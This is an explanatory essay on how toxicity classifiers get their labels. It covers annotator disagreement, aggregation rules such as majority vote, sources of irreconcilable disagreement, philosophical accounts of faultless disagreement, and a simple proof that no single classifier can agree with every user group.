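# Whether a classifier can satisfy every user group, and how to choose whose labels it follows

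## How a classifier gets its labels, and who lives with its decisions

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether a comment is rude, abusive or threatening. News sites, forums and social networks use them because they receive more comments than their staff can read. The best-known is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that its traffic peaked at 500 million requests a day and names the New York Times and Vox Media among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. The service is due to close on December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw attributes to lower demand for a standalone tool in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

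Developers build a toxicity classifier of this kind through supervised learning. They collect comments, pay people to label each one, and let an algorithm find the patterns of wording that go with each label, instead of writing a list of rules that defines toxicity. The people who supply the labels are called annotators. A comment's ground truth is the label that developers treat as correct when they train or score the classifier. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that practitioners create ground truth rather than discover it, through their choices about whom to ask, what to ask and what to do when the answers differ. If annotators disagree, somebody has to decide whose labels the classifier will follow.

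### From five votes to a hidden comment

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers chose five as a compromise between coverage and cost. In a pilot where ten people rated every comment, the average of five ratings came within 10% of the ten-person average for 78% of comments, compared with 37% for two ratings.

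One of the comments, from Twitter, called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two annotators rated it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all.

A classifier that sorts comments into toxic and not toxic usually trains on one label per comment, so the developer needs an aggregation rule to turn several annotators' labels for each comment into one. The usual rule is majority vote, but someone must first decide where on the scale "toxic" begins. That choice can change the result even though the five annotators' ratings stay the same. Kumar and colleagues start at "moderately toxic", which makes the comment toxic by three votes to two. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which trains a classifier on the same data, starts at "slightly toxic", which makes the vote four to one. Starting at "very toxic" would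 make the comment not toxic by three votes to two.

After the three-to-two vote, the training data labels the comment "toxic" and keeps no record that two people disagreed. Such disagreement is common in this dataset, where all five annotators gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. Unanimous ratings would probably be more common on a typical forum, since Kumar and colleagues deliberately oversampled comments that people were likely to dispute.

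During training, an algorithm works through many thousands of labeled comments and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of the average gap between predictions and labels. The finished classifier then scores comments that no annotator has read. Suppose someone posts a similar insult under a news article and the classifier gives it a score of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the classifier is Perspective, this score does not mean that 86% of people would find the insult toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores correspond neither to the severity of a comment nor to agreement among annotators. When Kumar and colleagues examined content that Perspective rated 90% likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed.

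The score has no effect until a site sets a threshold. In The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software for news organisations, the default is 0.8. The insult scores 0.86, so the software warns the commenter, who may rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software holds it in a queue for a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. The settings page for the feature, The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, describes the outcome only as rejection. A site that raised its threshold to 0.9 would publish the insult, even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

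Removing a comment also requires a judgement that the annotators did not make when they rated toxicity. When Kumar and colleagues asked about it separately, participants said they would not have wanted to see 37% of the comments they rated slightly toxic or worse, and 30% of participants said they would never have removed a comment from a platform.

### Training on every annotator's label

A developer can skip the vote and train on all five labels, but the classifier may still favour the largest group. Gordon and colleagues explain that training minimises the loss, and the algorithm does this by accurately predicting the opinions of the largest group of annotators.

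A small calculation makes this concrete. The meme comment has three labels of 1 (toxic) and two of 0 (not toxic). The classifier receives only the text, so it must give the comment a single score, *p*, whoever is judging. Under the common log loss, each label of 1 costs −log *p* and each label of 0 costs −log(1 − *p*). The average cost is

−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest where 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*), that is, at *p* = 0.6. The score preserves the split. The decision does not: with a threshold of 0.5 the comment comes down, exactly as it would after a majority vote.

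If 90% of the annotators come from a community where a phrase is banter, and 10% from one where it is a slur, the score with the lowest average loss is 0.1, and any threshold above that leaves the phrase up. If the two communities differ in this way over many phrases, the smaller one loses nearly every time. That makes it a persistent minority, a group that others outvote on most of the contested items. The score also doesn't show who the 10% are.

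A model that also takes the annotator's identity as an input, like the one Gordon and colleagues built, can avoid this averaging because it can predict a different label for each person. But a site that shows or hides a comment for everybody still has to turn those predictions into one decision.

### Who the users are

A user group is a set of people whom a classifier's decisions affect, such as a community, the targets of abuse or the holders of a political view. These people relate to a comment in different ways. The insult under the news article has an author, who receives the warning and may have the post removed, and a target, whom it calls a lunatic. Other readers see the thread with or without the comment. A moderator reviews the comments in the queue. The annotators labelled different comments, perhaps years earlier, and may never visit the site.

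The annotators need not resemble anyone else on that list. Kumar and colleagues recruited only adults living in the United States, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. Of the participants, 71% were white and not Hispanic, 16% identified as LGBTQ+ and 3% were 65 or older. A forum for LGBTQ+ teenagers or a gardening site for British pensioners would have quite different readers.

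The mismatch matters because ratings vary with experience. Some 29% of participants had been targets of toxic content, and their odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.48 times those of the others, after adjusting for other traits. For LGBTQ+ participants the ratio was 1.64. People who had witnessed abuse of others had lower odds, with a ratio of 0.78, perhaps because they had grown used to it. These are correlations, and participants answered the questions about their past after the rating task, which may have affected their answers. A study by Jigsaw's own researchers, listed on the Perspective API website, found that raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled toxicity in identity-related comments.

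Hiring experts to label data does not remove the problem. Munir and colleagues describe work on text simplification in which academic and clinical experts overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities would understand, so the experts' ground truth was invalid for the readers who needed the simpler text.

A site can seldom check how well the annotators match its users. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw did not document the demographics of the people who labelled Perspective's training data. Academic papers rarely report annotators' demographics either. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from papers in natural language processing. For tasks from 2022 to 2025, papers reported the annotators' gender in 8.3% of cases, age in 7.3% and political orientation in 0.7%.

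### How common the single label still is

In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe as foundational a statistical method for reducing annotations to one label, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that each item has one hidden true label, treats any other label as an annotator's error, and estimates how error-prone each annotator is. This assumption is sensible when the label is a matter of fact, but with the meme comment it would class at least two honest opinions as mistakes. Xu and Jurgens survey more than 110 works and find researchers moving away from the assumption of one true label, towards models that predict the disagreement itself.

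Practice has changed less. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 464 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025 had a stated procedure for settling disagreements. Of these, 228 used majority vote and 105 had annotators discuss until they agreed. Only 11 used soft labels, which record the share of annotators behind each answer instead of selecting one. The other 1,437 tasks had no stated procedure, but this category includes simple averages and tasks with one annotator per item, so the full extent of majority voting is unclear. The team used a language model to extract these details from the papers, so a count as small as 11 is approximate. Papers on socially loaded language, such as hate speech and humour, may use soft labels more often than the rest. In their rating-scale tasks, soft labels made up 25% of the procedures and majority vote 50%, but the whole audit found only 14 soft-label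 tasks, so the 25% can represent only a handful of cases.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) treats majority vote as the most commonly used baseline, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a single "hard" label per item as more common than a soft one. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful posts about US elections, uses the majority label from three annotators as ground truth. It cites a theoretical result that label errors fall exponentially as the number of annotators grows, which helps only if each post has a correct label.

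Language models now supply many labels, which people then check. Munir and colleagues warn that a checker tends to confirm any plausible suggestion. Machine labels also agree more with the majority of human coders than with individual coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with each of three human coders and then with the coders' majority label. Agreement with the majority label was 0.08 higher on average on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Part of the difference may come from the coders' random mistakes cancelling out in the vote. Even so, a developer who tests a model only against majority labels will usually get a higher agreement score than a comparison with individual coders would give.

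### The question and its three parts

Gordon and colleagues wrote in 2022 that on tasks where annotators disagree as much as they do about toxicity, "it is impossible to create a classifier that makes every user happy", so developers have to make a choice. The reasoning is that if two groups would give a comment opposite labels, and the site makes one decision about it for everyone, that decision goes against one of the groups.

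However, happiness with a classifier can mean either agreement or acceptance. Agreement with a group is the share of items on which the classifier's decision matches the label the group's members would give. Acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision as legitimate, whether or not one would have made it. A reader who would have left the meme comment up may still accept its removal if she respects the site's rules. So proving that a classifier cannot agree with everyone doesn't prove that some people must reject its decisions.

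Not every difference between labels supports the argument. Irreconcilable disagreement is what remains after developers correct errors, clarify the instructions and supply missing context. People also contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time. An annotator's primary label is the one they would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly. Two people with the same primary label may still answer differently on a given occasion, and a vote between them would then record a disagreement that hardly exists.

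Gordon and colleagues' claim has three parts, and a critic can accept some of them without the rest. The first is that no classifier can agree with everybody. Whether that holds depends on how much disagreement is irreconcilable, and on whether a site could avoid a common decision, for instance by giving each reader a separate filter. The second is that developers should choose explicitly whose labels the classifier follows. Gordon and colleagues object that majority vote settles conflicts without anyone having to say so, and they ask developers to write down a jury composition, a stated list of which people or groups determine the classifier's decision, and in what proportion. The third is that the machine-learning practitioner, the person who builds or deploys the classifier, should make that choice. A critic could accept the first two parts and still hold that the choice belongs to the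 readers, or to the people whom the insults are about.

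## When disagreement about a label is irreconcilable

The five annotators who read the comment about "a weirdo making memes online" gave it four different ratings, and the ratings alone don't show why. One annotator may have clicked the wrong button. Another may have pictured friends teasing each other, while a third pictured strangers ganging up on someone. Some may have taken "toxic" to mean harmful and others to mean rude. Or all five may have understood the comment and the question in the same way but disagreed about how much mockery people should have to put up with online, which is a difference over values and the only one of these differences that would count as irreconcilable.

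### Four sources of disagreement and how to test for them

A slip is a label that the annotator would take back on a second look. To find slips, a developer can show the same person the same comment again later, without their earlier answer. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such self-consistency checks as a complement to comparing annotators with each other, and reports no known earlier use of them in hate speech research. People contradict themselves often enough to make the check useful, but it misses errors that they repeat. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly fails to notice it. That annotator labels "Whatever you say, boss" inoffensive both times, so the two seem to hold different standards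 even though they share the same one.

An item is ambiguous when its words support several readings, or when the annotator lacks the information to choose between them. Adding context should then bring each annotator closer to a definite answer. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, built a rating tool that separates this uncertainty from disagreement. Each annotator marks the range of toxicity ratings they would accept, instead of a single point. The tool measures ambiguity by the average width of the ranges, and disagreement by how little they overlap compared with randomly placed ranges of the same width. On a scale from 0 to 1, two annotators who mark 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 are both fairly sure, and they disagree. If both mark 0.2 to 0.8, they agree, but neither has a firm view.

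Chen and Zhang tried the tool on 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Twenty-five workers saw only the comments, and another 25 also saw the message each comment replied to. The added context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. Across all 50, however, average disagreement rose by 3.54%, which did not meet their threshold for statistical significance. Chen and Zhang suggest that once annotators understood the setting, they may have discovered that they meant different things by toxicity. The 25.7% reduction comes from only five comments, and extreme scores tend to move back toward the average when measured again, even if nothing has changed. Still, new guidelines had no significant effect on the ambiguity of those same comments, so the context probably caused some of the reduction.

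Annotators may disagree because unclear instructions have led them to answer different questions without realising it. If so, rewriting the instructions should make the disagreement go away. Even the stated purpose of a task can change the answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Likewise, an annotator who knows that a "toxic" label will remove a post may set a higher bar than one who thinks the label only describes it.

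People differ in values or standpoint when they know the same facts and answer the same question but still weigh what they see differently, often because of their experiences. Deliberation is the natural test, since a disagreement that rests on an overlooked detail should end when somebody points it out. In *Cicero* (2019), crowd workers who argued over their answers in real time became 16.7 percentage points more accurate at extracting facts from sentences, a task with right answers.

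In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) let workers conclude that a disagreement couldn't be resolved, whereas most experiments of this kind assume that every discussion should end in agreement. They put workers into groups of three, each with one dissenter, to discuss whether an Amazon review was sarcastic or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. After two rounds of chat, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and picked reasons for the disagreement from a list. If everyone in a group attributed the disagreement to personal taste, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of those in a group where nobody did. The same comparison gave odds of a little under a quarter for fuzzy definitions, and also for contradictory evidence in the text. Workers gave these reasons after the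 discussion, so some may have chosen them to explain a failure they already expected.

Agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the disagreement was reconcilable, because some dissenters probably gave way without changing their minds. Groups whose members contributed equally settled fewer cases than groups where one person wrote much more than another, and workers could earn a 50-cent bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer. Continued disagreement doesn't prove that a case is irreconcilable either, because these workers had roughly half an hour for ten tasks and may never have reached the argument that would have changed their minds.

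Deliberation seems to reduce disagreement less on toxicity than on more technical questions. Chen and Zhang had workers discuss contested comments and write guidelines to prevent similar disputes, then gave the guidelines to new annotators. Disagreement on the most contested tenth of items fell by 11.2% for toxicity and 22.2% for word similarity. One guideline was "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic," but two people could accept it and still disagree about whether "little lunatic" is demeaning or a joke.

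### The same 200 posts under three sets of instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of annotation that a developer may want. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, as in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they apply someone else's rule, so that the dataset encodes "one specific belief". Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings are descriptive, but a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels. Many datasets fall somewhere in between because nobody told the annotators which kind to do.

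To show how much this matters, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. The groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order, and only their instructions differed.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
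| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion, whatever others might think | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; disregard your own feelings | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question as the prescriptive group | A short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.50% | 0.15 |

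Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators after allowing for chance. Let *P* be the share of pairs of annotators who give a post the same label, averaged over all posts. Let *C* be the share that would match if everyone handed out labels at random, in the same overall proportions. Then

κ = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The descriptive group's 73.90% sounds respectable, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. That happens when one label makes up around four fifths of the answers, because two people who each give the same label four times in five will match 68% of the time by luck (0.8² + 0.2²). The annotators covered only a fifth of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. With detailed guidelines they covered 78% of it.

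Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a project on posts from Myanmar, gives an example with Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators. One of 100 posts is hateful, and one annotator spots it while the other marks every post harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0.0. This makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare, but Röttger and colleagues' three groups labelled the same posts.

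Annotators in the control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, with a definition but without the detailed guidelines. They agreed no more than the descriptive group, who gave their personal opinions. The two groups also split over mostly the same posts, which suggests that people fall back on their own views when a definition is short. With the full guidelines, the share of annotator pairs who disagreed fell from 27.5% to 6.3%. Röttger and colleagues had chosen only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. The guidelines therefore reduced disagreement even on contentious posts, but the kappas of 0.20 and 0.15 exaggerate how much people would disagree about ordinary ones.

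The figure of 93.72% measures how consistently the 20 people in the prescriptive group interpreted one set of guidelines. They were instructed to set aside what they personally found hateful, and an annotator can apply a rule accurately while thinking it wrong. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of them would have written the same guidelines, or that most disagreement about hate speech comes from poor instructions.

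In the case of the meme comment, a written definition moves the dispute from the label to the definition itself. Under the control group's definition, the comment is not hate speech, however abusive it may be, because people who make memes are not a protected group. All five of Kumar and colleagues' annotators could quickly agree on that. Anyone who thinks that personal ridicule drives people off a site would then have to take their objection to whoever wrote the definition. Röttger and colleagues accept that writing guidelines means deciding which belief to encode, and that the process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. But written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge that belief, and this advantage extends to newer classifiers that read a written policy directly.

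To learn whether new instructions cleared up a misunderstanding or only overruled a point of view, a developer can ask annotators whether the rule covers each post and whether it should. If annotators come to agree on both questions, the old instructions caused the disagreement. If they agree on what the rule covers but not on what it should cover, they still disagree about values.

### Separating noise from a group's point of view

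Few developers have the resources to run all these tests on every comment. Statistical models require less work because they look for patterns in existing labels. Dawid and Skene's method counts dissent as error, and Fleisig and colleagues think this habit is reinforced by confusion between two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but isn't necessarily prejudiced. A member of the community under discussion may understand a comment better than the other annotators do, in which case the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice.

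*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows a separate true label for each group. It assumes that an annotator either gives the label that is true for their group or "spams", answering from a personal habit unrelated to the item. The model uses all the labels and each annotator's group membership to estimate each group's true label for each item and each annotator's reliability. It rates annotators as reliable if they regularly match their own group, even when they depart from the majority, and treats those who match neither as noise.

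The researchers first simulated data so that they knew the right answers. They created 150 annotators, four fifths in a majority group and one fifth in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. Across runs with different amounts of spam and real disagreement, the model's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated with their true reliability at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes one true label per item. A developer who relied on MACE could therefore mistake systematic disagreement for careless work.

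Small groups need many more labels per item. In simulations with 10% spam, where the groups truly differed on 20% of the items, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's view with 92% accuracy if the minority made up 30% of the annotators. If it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach that accuracy. The main obstacle is random sampling, since five randomly chosen annotators will include nobody from a 10% group about 59% of the time. The 92% should also be compared with the roughly 80% accuracy of assuming that the minority always agrees with the majority. The simulation also favours the model, because both rest on the assumption that all members of a group share one true label.

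Ivey and colleagues got mixed results on real data. They trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on labels from their model predicted each group's answers better than classifiers trained on majority-vote, MACE or raw labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to toxicity, they found no significant difference between the methods. They infer that the offensiveness ratings did not vary systematically between these groups, even though most of the examples were highly subjective. For instance, some annotators took offence at an encouraging remark because it contained a swear word.

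People can evidently disagree a lot about offence without dividing along demographic lines. Fleisig and colleagues reach a similar view from earlier studies of hate speech, where race helped to predict annotators' labels but gender and education did not. Annotators' social media habits and their opinions on whether toxic content is a problem helped greatly to predict their labels. A model given only an annotator's age or gender would classify such considered disagreement as spam.

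Chew and colleagues ask a prior question, whether a task behaves as if it had one true label at all. In their framework, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* depends on

- μ*ⱼ*, the reading of the item that people share
- δ*ᵢⱼ*, this annotator's own stable departure from that reading
- β*ⱼ*, how difficult the item is for everyone
- ρ*ᵢ*, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness or carelessness
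- σ*ᵢⱼₜ*, momentary noise, such as fatigue.

Only δ represents a real difference of interpretation. To estimate the parts, the researchers needed people who had judged the same items more than once. They used a dataset on natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators had labelled 500 items and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had given them.

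Whether labeling errors vary more by item or by annotator depends on what counts as an error. Measured against the consensus, errors vary mostly by item, with a standard deviation of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. Measured against each annotator's own later verdict, they vary widely by annotator (1.19) and hardly at all by item (0.05). Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, but annotators were more likely to stand by their own labels on those items, with odds of later rejecting them about a third lower.

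Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but their last analysis supports this less than they suggest. It predicts whether one annotator will accept another's label. They state in advance that if truths are individual, the variance between labellers, and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, should far exceed the variance between items. The estimates were 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The variance between judges was highest, at 1.16, but differences in strictness would produce this even if judges read every item alike. All the estimates about people rest on four annotators, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise on toxicity. Chew and colleagues themselves call the results evidence towards plural truths, not proof, since two people may regularly agree because they share the same training or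 bad habit.

### Whether a contested label has a correct answer

Even a stable difference between groups could be due to one group repeatedly making the same mistake. Suppose two annotators, Ada and Ben, have applied every test to the meme comment. They have read the whole thread, agree that "toxic" means something nobody should have to put up with in a discussion, and have heard each other out. Ada still calls the comment toxic and Ben still doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether one of them must be wrong.

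Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Most people think that this happens, at least in matters of taste, but a short proof seems to rule it out. Suppose Ada believes that the comment is toxic and Ben believes that it is not. If it is toxic, Ben believes something untrue, and if it is not, Ada does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake either way.

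Realists accept the proof. They think the comment is either toxic or not, regardless of anyone's opinion, so either Ada or Ben is wrong even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores a distinction people commonly draw. If two people count different numbers of chairs in a room, they assume someone has miscounted, but if they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume either of them is mistaken.

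A milder realism grants that both parties may have reasoned flawlessly from all the evidence, even though one of them reached a false conclusion. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a method that leads careful and fully informed people to false beliefs hardly seems flawless. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a version in which both sides follow the norms for forming beliefs and one side is still wrong. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realism allows such cases, provided that "faultless" is a claim about how people come to know things.

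Even if realism were true, a classifier could not match everyone's labels, because hiding the comment would contradict Ben's label whether or not he was mistaken. But realism would give the developer a better reason for choosing, since she could follow Ada's labels because they are correct. She would need a way to tell that they are, and Ada and Ben have already tried the ordinary ways and still disagree. Counting votes would help only if most people were more likely to be right about toxicity than wrong, which would not hold if the majority shared a blind spot. She might instead trust people who have been targets of abuse, but she would need evidence that they judge toxicity better. Identifying the correct labels is hardest for the milder realist, who has conceded that neither side's reasoning contains an error.

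Another response is to deny that Ada and Ben contradict each other. According to what Kölbel calls indexical relativism, "the comment is toxic" means something like "the comment is toxic by my standards", so Ada and Ben can both be right, as when one person says "I'm hungry" and another says "I'm not". Röttger and colleagues' descriptive prompt makes this reading explicit by asking what the annotator personally feels. All 20 people in that group could have answered truthfully, so a developer who treated the minority's answers as errors would have misunderstood what the prompt asked.

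However, indexical relativism has an awkward consequence as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "toxic". Suppose Ben talks to people who left the site after months of such jokes, and decides he was wrong about the comment. An indexical relativist must say that his earlier belief was true, because it correctly reported his standards at the time. Kölbel thinks people should be able to call their own past judgements false. He also considers expressivism, on which Ada's verdict expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. If attitudes cannot contradict each other, there is again no disagreement to explain. If they can, he shows that the proof can be restated without mentioning truth.

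Kölbel's own solution keeps the contradiction but gives up the idea that truth is the same for everyone. Ada and Ben disagree about a single proposition, which is true from her perspective and false from his. People are mistaken when they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective, so Ben can still be wrong if, for instance, he has misread the comment. Not every subject allows faultless disagreement. Kölbel argues that when people learn a language, they also learn where they must agree, as with the number of chairs, and where they may differ because the right belief depends on the believer's own constitution, as with food.

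Disagreement about toxicity is probably unlike disagreement about food once a label affects other people. Ada can keep eating sardines if Ben dislikes them, but if his verdict on the comment becomes training data, it helps determine whether she has to read the next one. A relativist can consistently call both their verdicts faultless, but the site must act on one of them, and relativism provides no neutral basis for choosing.

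Relativism also changes what deliberation can achieve. *Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement of this kind never rationally requires either party to revise their view. If that is right, Ben's disagreement alone gives Ada no reason to reconsider, though talking to him could still expose mistakes she has made by her own standards.

Ada and Ben might also mean different things by the same word. Cohnitz and Marques's *Disagreements* notes that such "merely verbal" disputes may not be disagreements at all. Better instructions should resolve them. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) discusses a harder case, where people argue over a concept they share, offer respectable reasons and never settle the matter. His examples include art and democracy.

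He illustrates the idea with a championship that has no scores and no judges. The champions are whichever team plays the game best, and each team has a style of its own. All of them bowl at targets, but one concentrates on speed, another on direction, another on spin. Everyone accepts that each of these qualities counts for something, and the supporters differ over which counts most. For Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if it meets five conditions:

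1. It credits people with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

"Toxic" meets the first condition awkwardly, because it condemns. Its opposite, a good conversation, fits better. Ada may put respect for persons first and label a comment toxic because it contains the word "lunatic", while Ben may put freedom to joke first and read the word as harmless exaggeration. New forms of mockery keep appearing, so no guideline is likely to define the concept permanently. The fifth condition is the doubtful one for crowd workers, because they label alone and may never learn that anyone disagrees with them.

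Gallie anticipated the objection that such people are just confused, like teams that wrongly believe they are all playing the same game. He answered that they share a concept if their rival versions all derive from an exemplar whose authority everyone accepts, such as an admired early team. It is unclear what the exemplar of good online conversation would be. If Ada has a support group in mind and Ben a comedy forum, it makes more sense to collect separate labels for insult and for harm than to keep arguing over "toxic". If they do share an exemplar, the developer has reason to keep both sides' labels and treat any guideline as provisional. A majority vote would not end their argument. In Gallie's championship, the team with the largest and loudest following counts as the "effective champions", but the other supporters can accept that and still believe their own team plays better.

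## Why no single classifier can agree with every group

Whichever philosopher is right about Ada and Ben, the site has to hide the meme comment or leave it up, and either decision contradicts one of them. The argument that no classifier can agree with every group applies the same reasoning to a whole stream of comments. It has three premises:

1. Two groups would label some of the comments differently.
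2. The site makes one decision about each comment, and that decision applies to everyone.
3. A classifier satisfies a group to the extent that its decisions match the group's labels.

The first premise is empirical, and the experiments on context, instructions and deliberation suggest that it is true of toxicity. The other two are easier to challenge, because separate filters would avoid a common decision and a group may accept a decision it disagrees with. But if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows by counting.

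### The proof

Suppose that groups A and B each have one label, toxic or not toxic, for every comment. (This ignores disagreement inside each group.) A group's error rate is the share of comments on which the classifier's decision contradicts the group's label. Let *D* be the share of comments that the two groups label differently, and count both groups' errors together:

- If the groups agree about a comment, the decision matches both labels or neither, which adds no errors or two.
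- If they disagree, one label is "toxic" and the other is "not toxic". The decision matches exactly one of them, which adds one error.

Write *a* and *b* for the two error rates, and *w* for the share of comments on which the groups agree and the classifier contradicts them both. Then

*a* + *b* = *D* + 2*w*.

Since *w* can't be negative, the two error rates add up to at least *D*, so the worse-served group's error rate is at least *D*/2.

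If 200 of 1,000 comments are disputed, *D* is 0.2. Even a classifier that gets all 800 undisputed comments right makes 200 errors when the two groups' errors are added together. It can follow each group on 100 of the disputed comments, which gives each group 100 errors, or it can always follow A, which gives A none and B 200. No other split brings both groups below 100 errors. Tossing a coin for each disputed comment gives each group 100 errors on average, and the total is still 200.

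Adding a third label, such as "not sure", doesn't resolve the conflict. If A calls an article credible and B calls it not credible, a classifier that answers "not sure" disagrees with both instead of just one.

With a third group, the classifier's errors can fall evenly across the groups or mostly on one. Suppose three groups split two against one on 300 comments, and the classifier always follows the majority. If each group is outvoted on 100 comments, each gets 100 errors. If the same group is outvoted every time, it is a persistent minority and gets all 300. The site could reduce that group's errors to 150 by following it on half the comments, but the other two groups would then get 150 errors each, raising the total from 300 to 450.

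A single disputed comment makes perfect agreement with every group impossible, but how much this matters in practice depends on the size of *D*. If two groups dispute 2% of comments, a classifier could contradict each of them on only 1%, which few people would notice.

### What more data can fix

Real classifiers also make mistakes that both groups would recognise. If the classifier gets 60 of the 800 undisputed comments wrong, each mistake counts once for each group, so the combined total is 200 + 120 = 320 errors. More training data or a better model could eliminate the 120, but it can't reduce the 200, because the proof covers every rule for turning a comment into one decision. The proof applies equally to a panel of human moderators. Even if a classifier could predict every reader's label perfectly, the site would still have to contradict one group on each disputed comment, though it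 would know in advance which readers those were.

Collecting more labels for each comment gives a better estimate of *D* but does not tend to reduce it. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a study of how people perceive classification mistakes, cites earlier research in which the proportion of annotators who disagreed usually stayed constant, even when an item had many annotations. To lower *D*, a developer has to change the labels people would give, for example by showing them missing context.

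### Separating slips from opinions

Counting conflicting labels doesn't show how far disagreement limits a classifier, because some of the conflicts are slips by annotators. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to estimate and remove these slips. The method treats every annotator as a group of one and estimates the proportion of annotators who would agree with each decision.

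The method compares decisions with annotators' primary labels (their usual answers). Nobody can observe these labels directly, so the first step is to estimate the flip probability, *f*, the chance that a given answer differs from the annotator's primary label.

Repeated questions make this possible. If an annotator answers the same yes-or-no question twice, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The first could be the flip, with probability *f*(1 − *f*), or the second could, with the same probability. The rate of self-disagreement, *r*, is therefore

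*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Few annotators see the same comment more than once. Gordon and colleagues found 100,696 repeated annotations in a public Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, most with between four and ten annotators. They sorted the comments into 20 bands by how the vote had split and pooled the repeats within each band, assuming that people contradict themselves about equally often on equally contested comments. In the band that includes comments that 60% of annotators labeled "toxic", annotators disagreed with themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip probability of 0.176.

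The next step is to correct the vote. Let *s* be the observed share of "toxic" labels and *s\** the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic". An observed "toxic" label comes either from someone who holds that view and didn't flip, or from someone who holds the opposite view and did:

*s* = *s\**(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s\**)*f*, so *s\** = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*).

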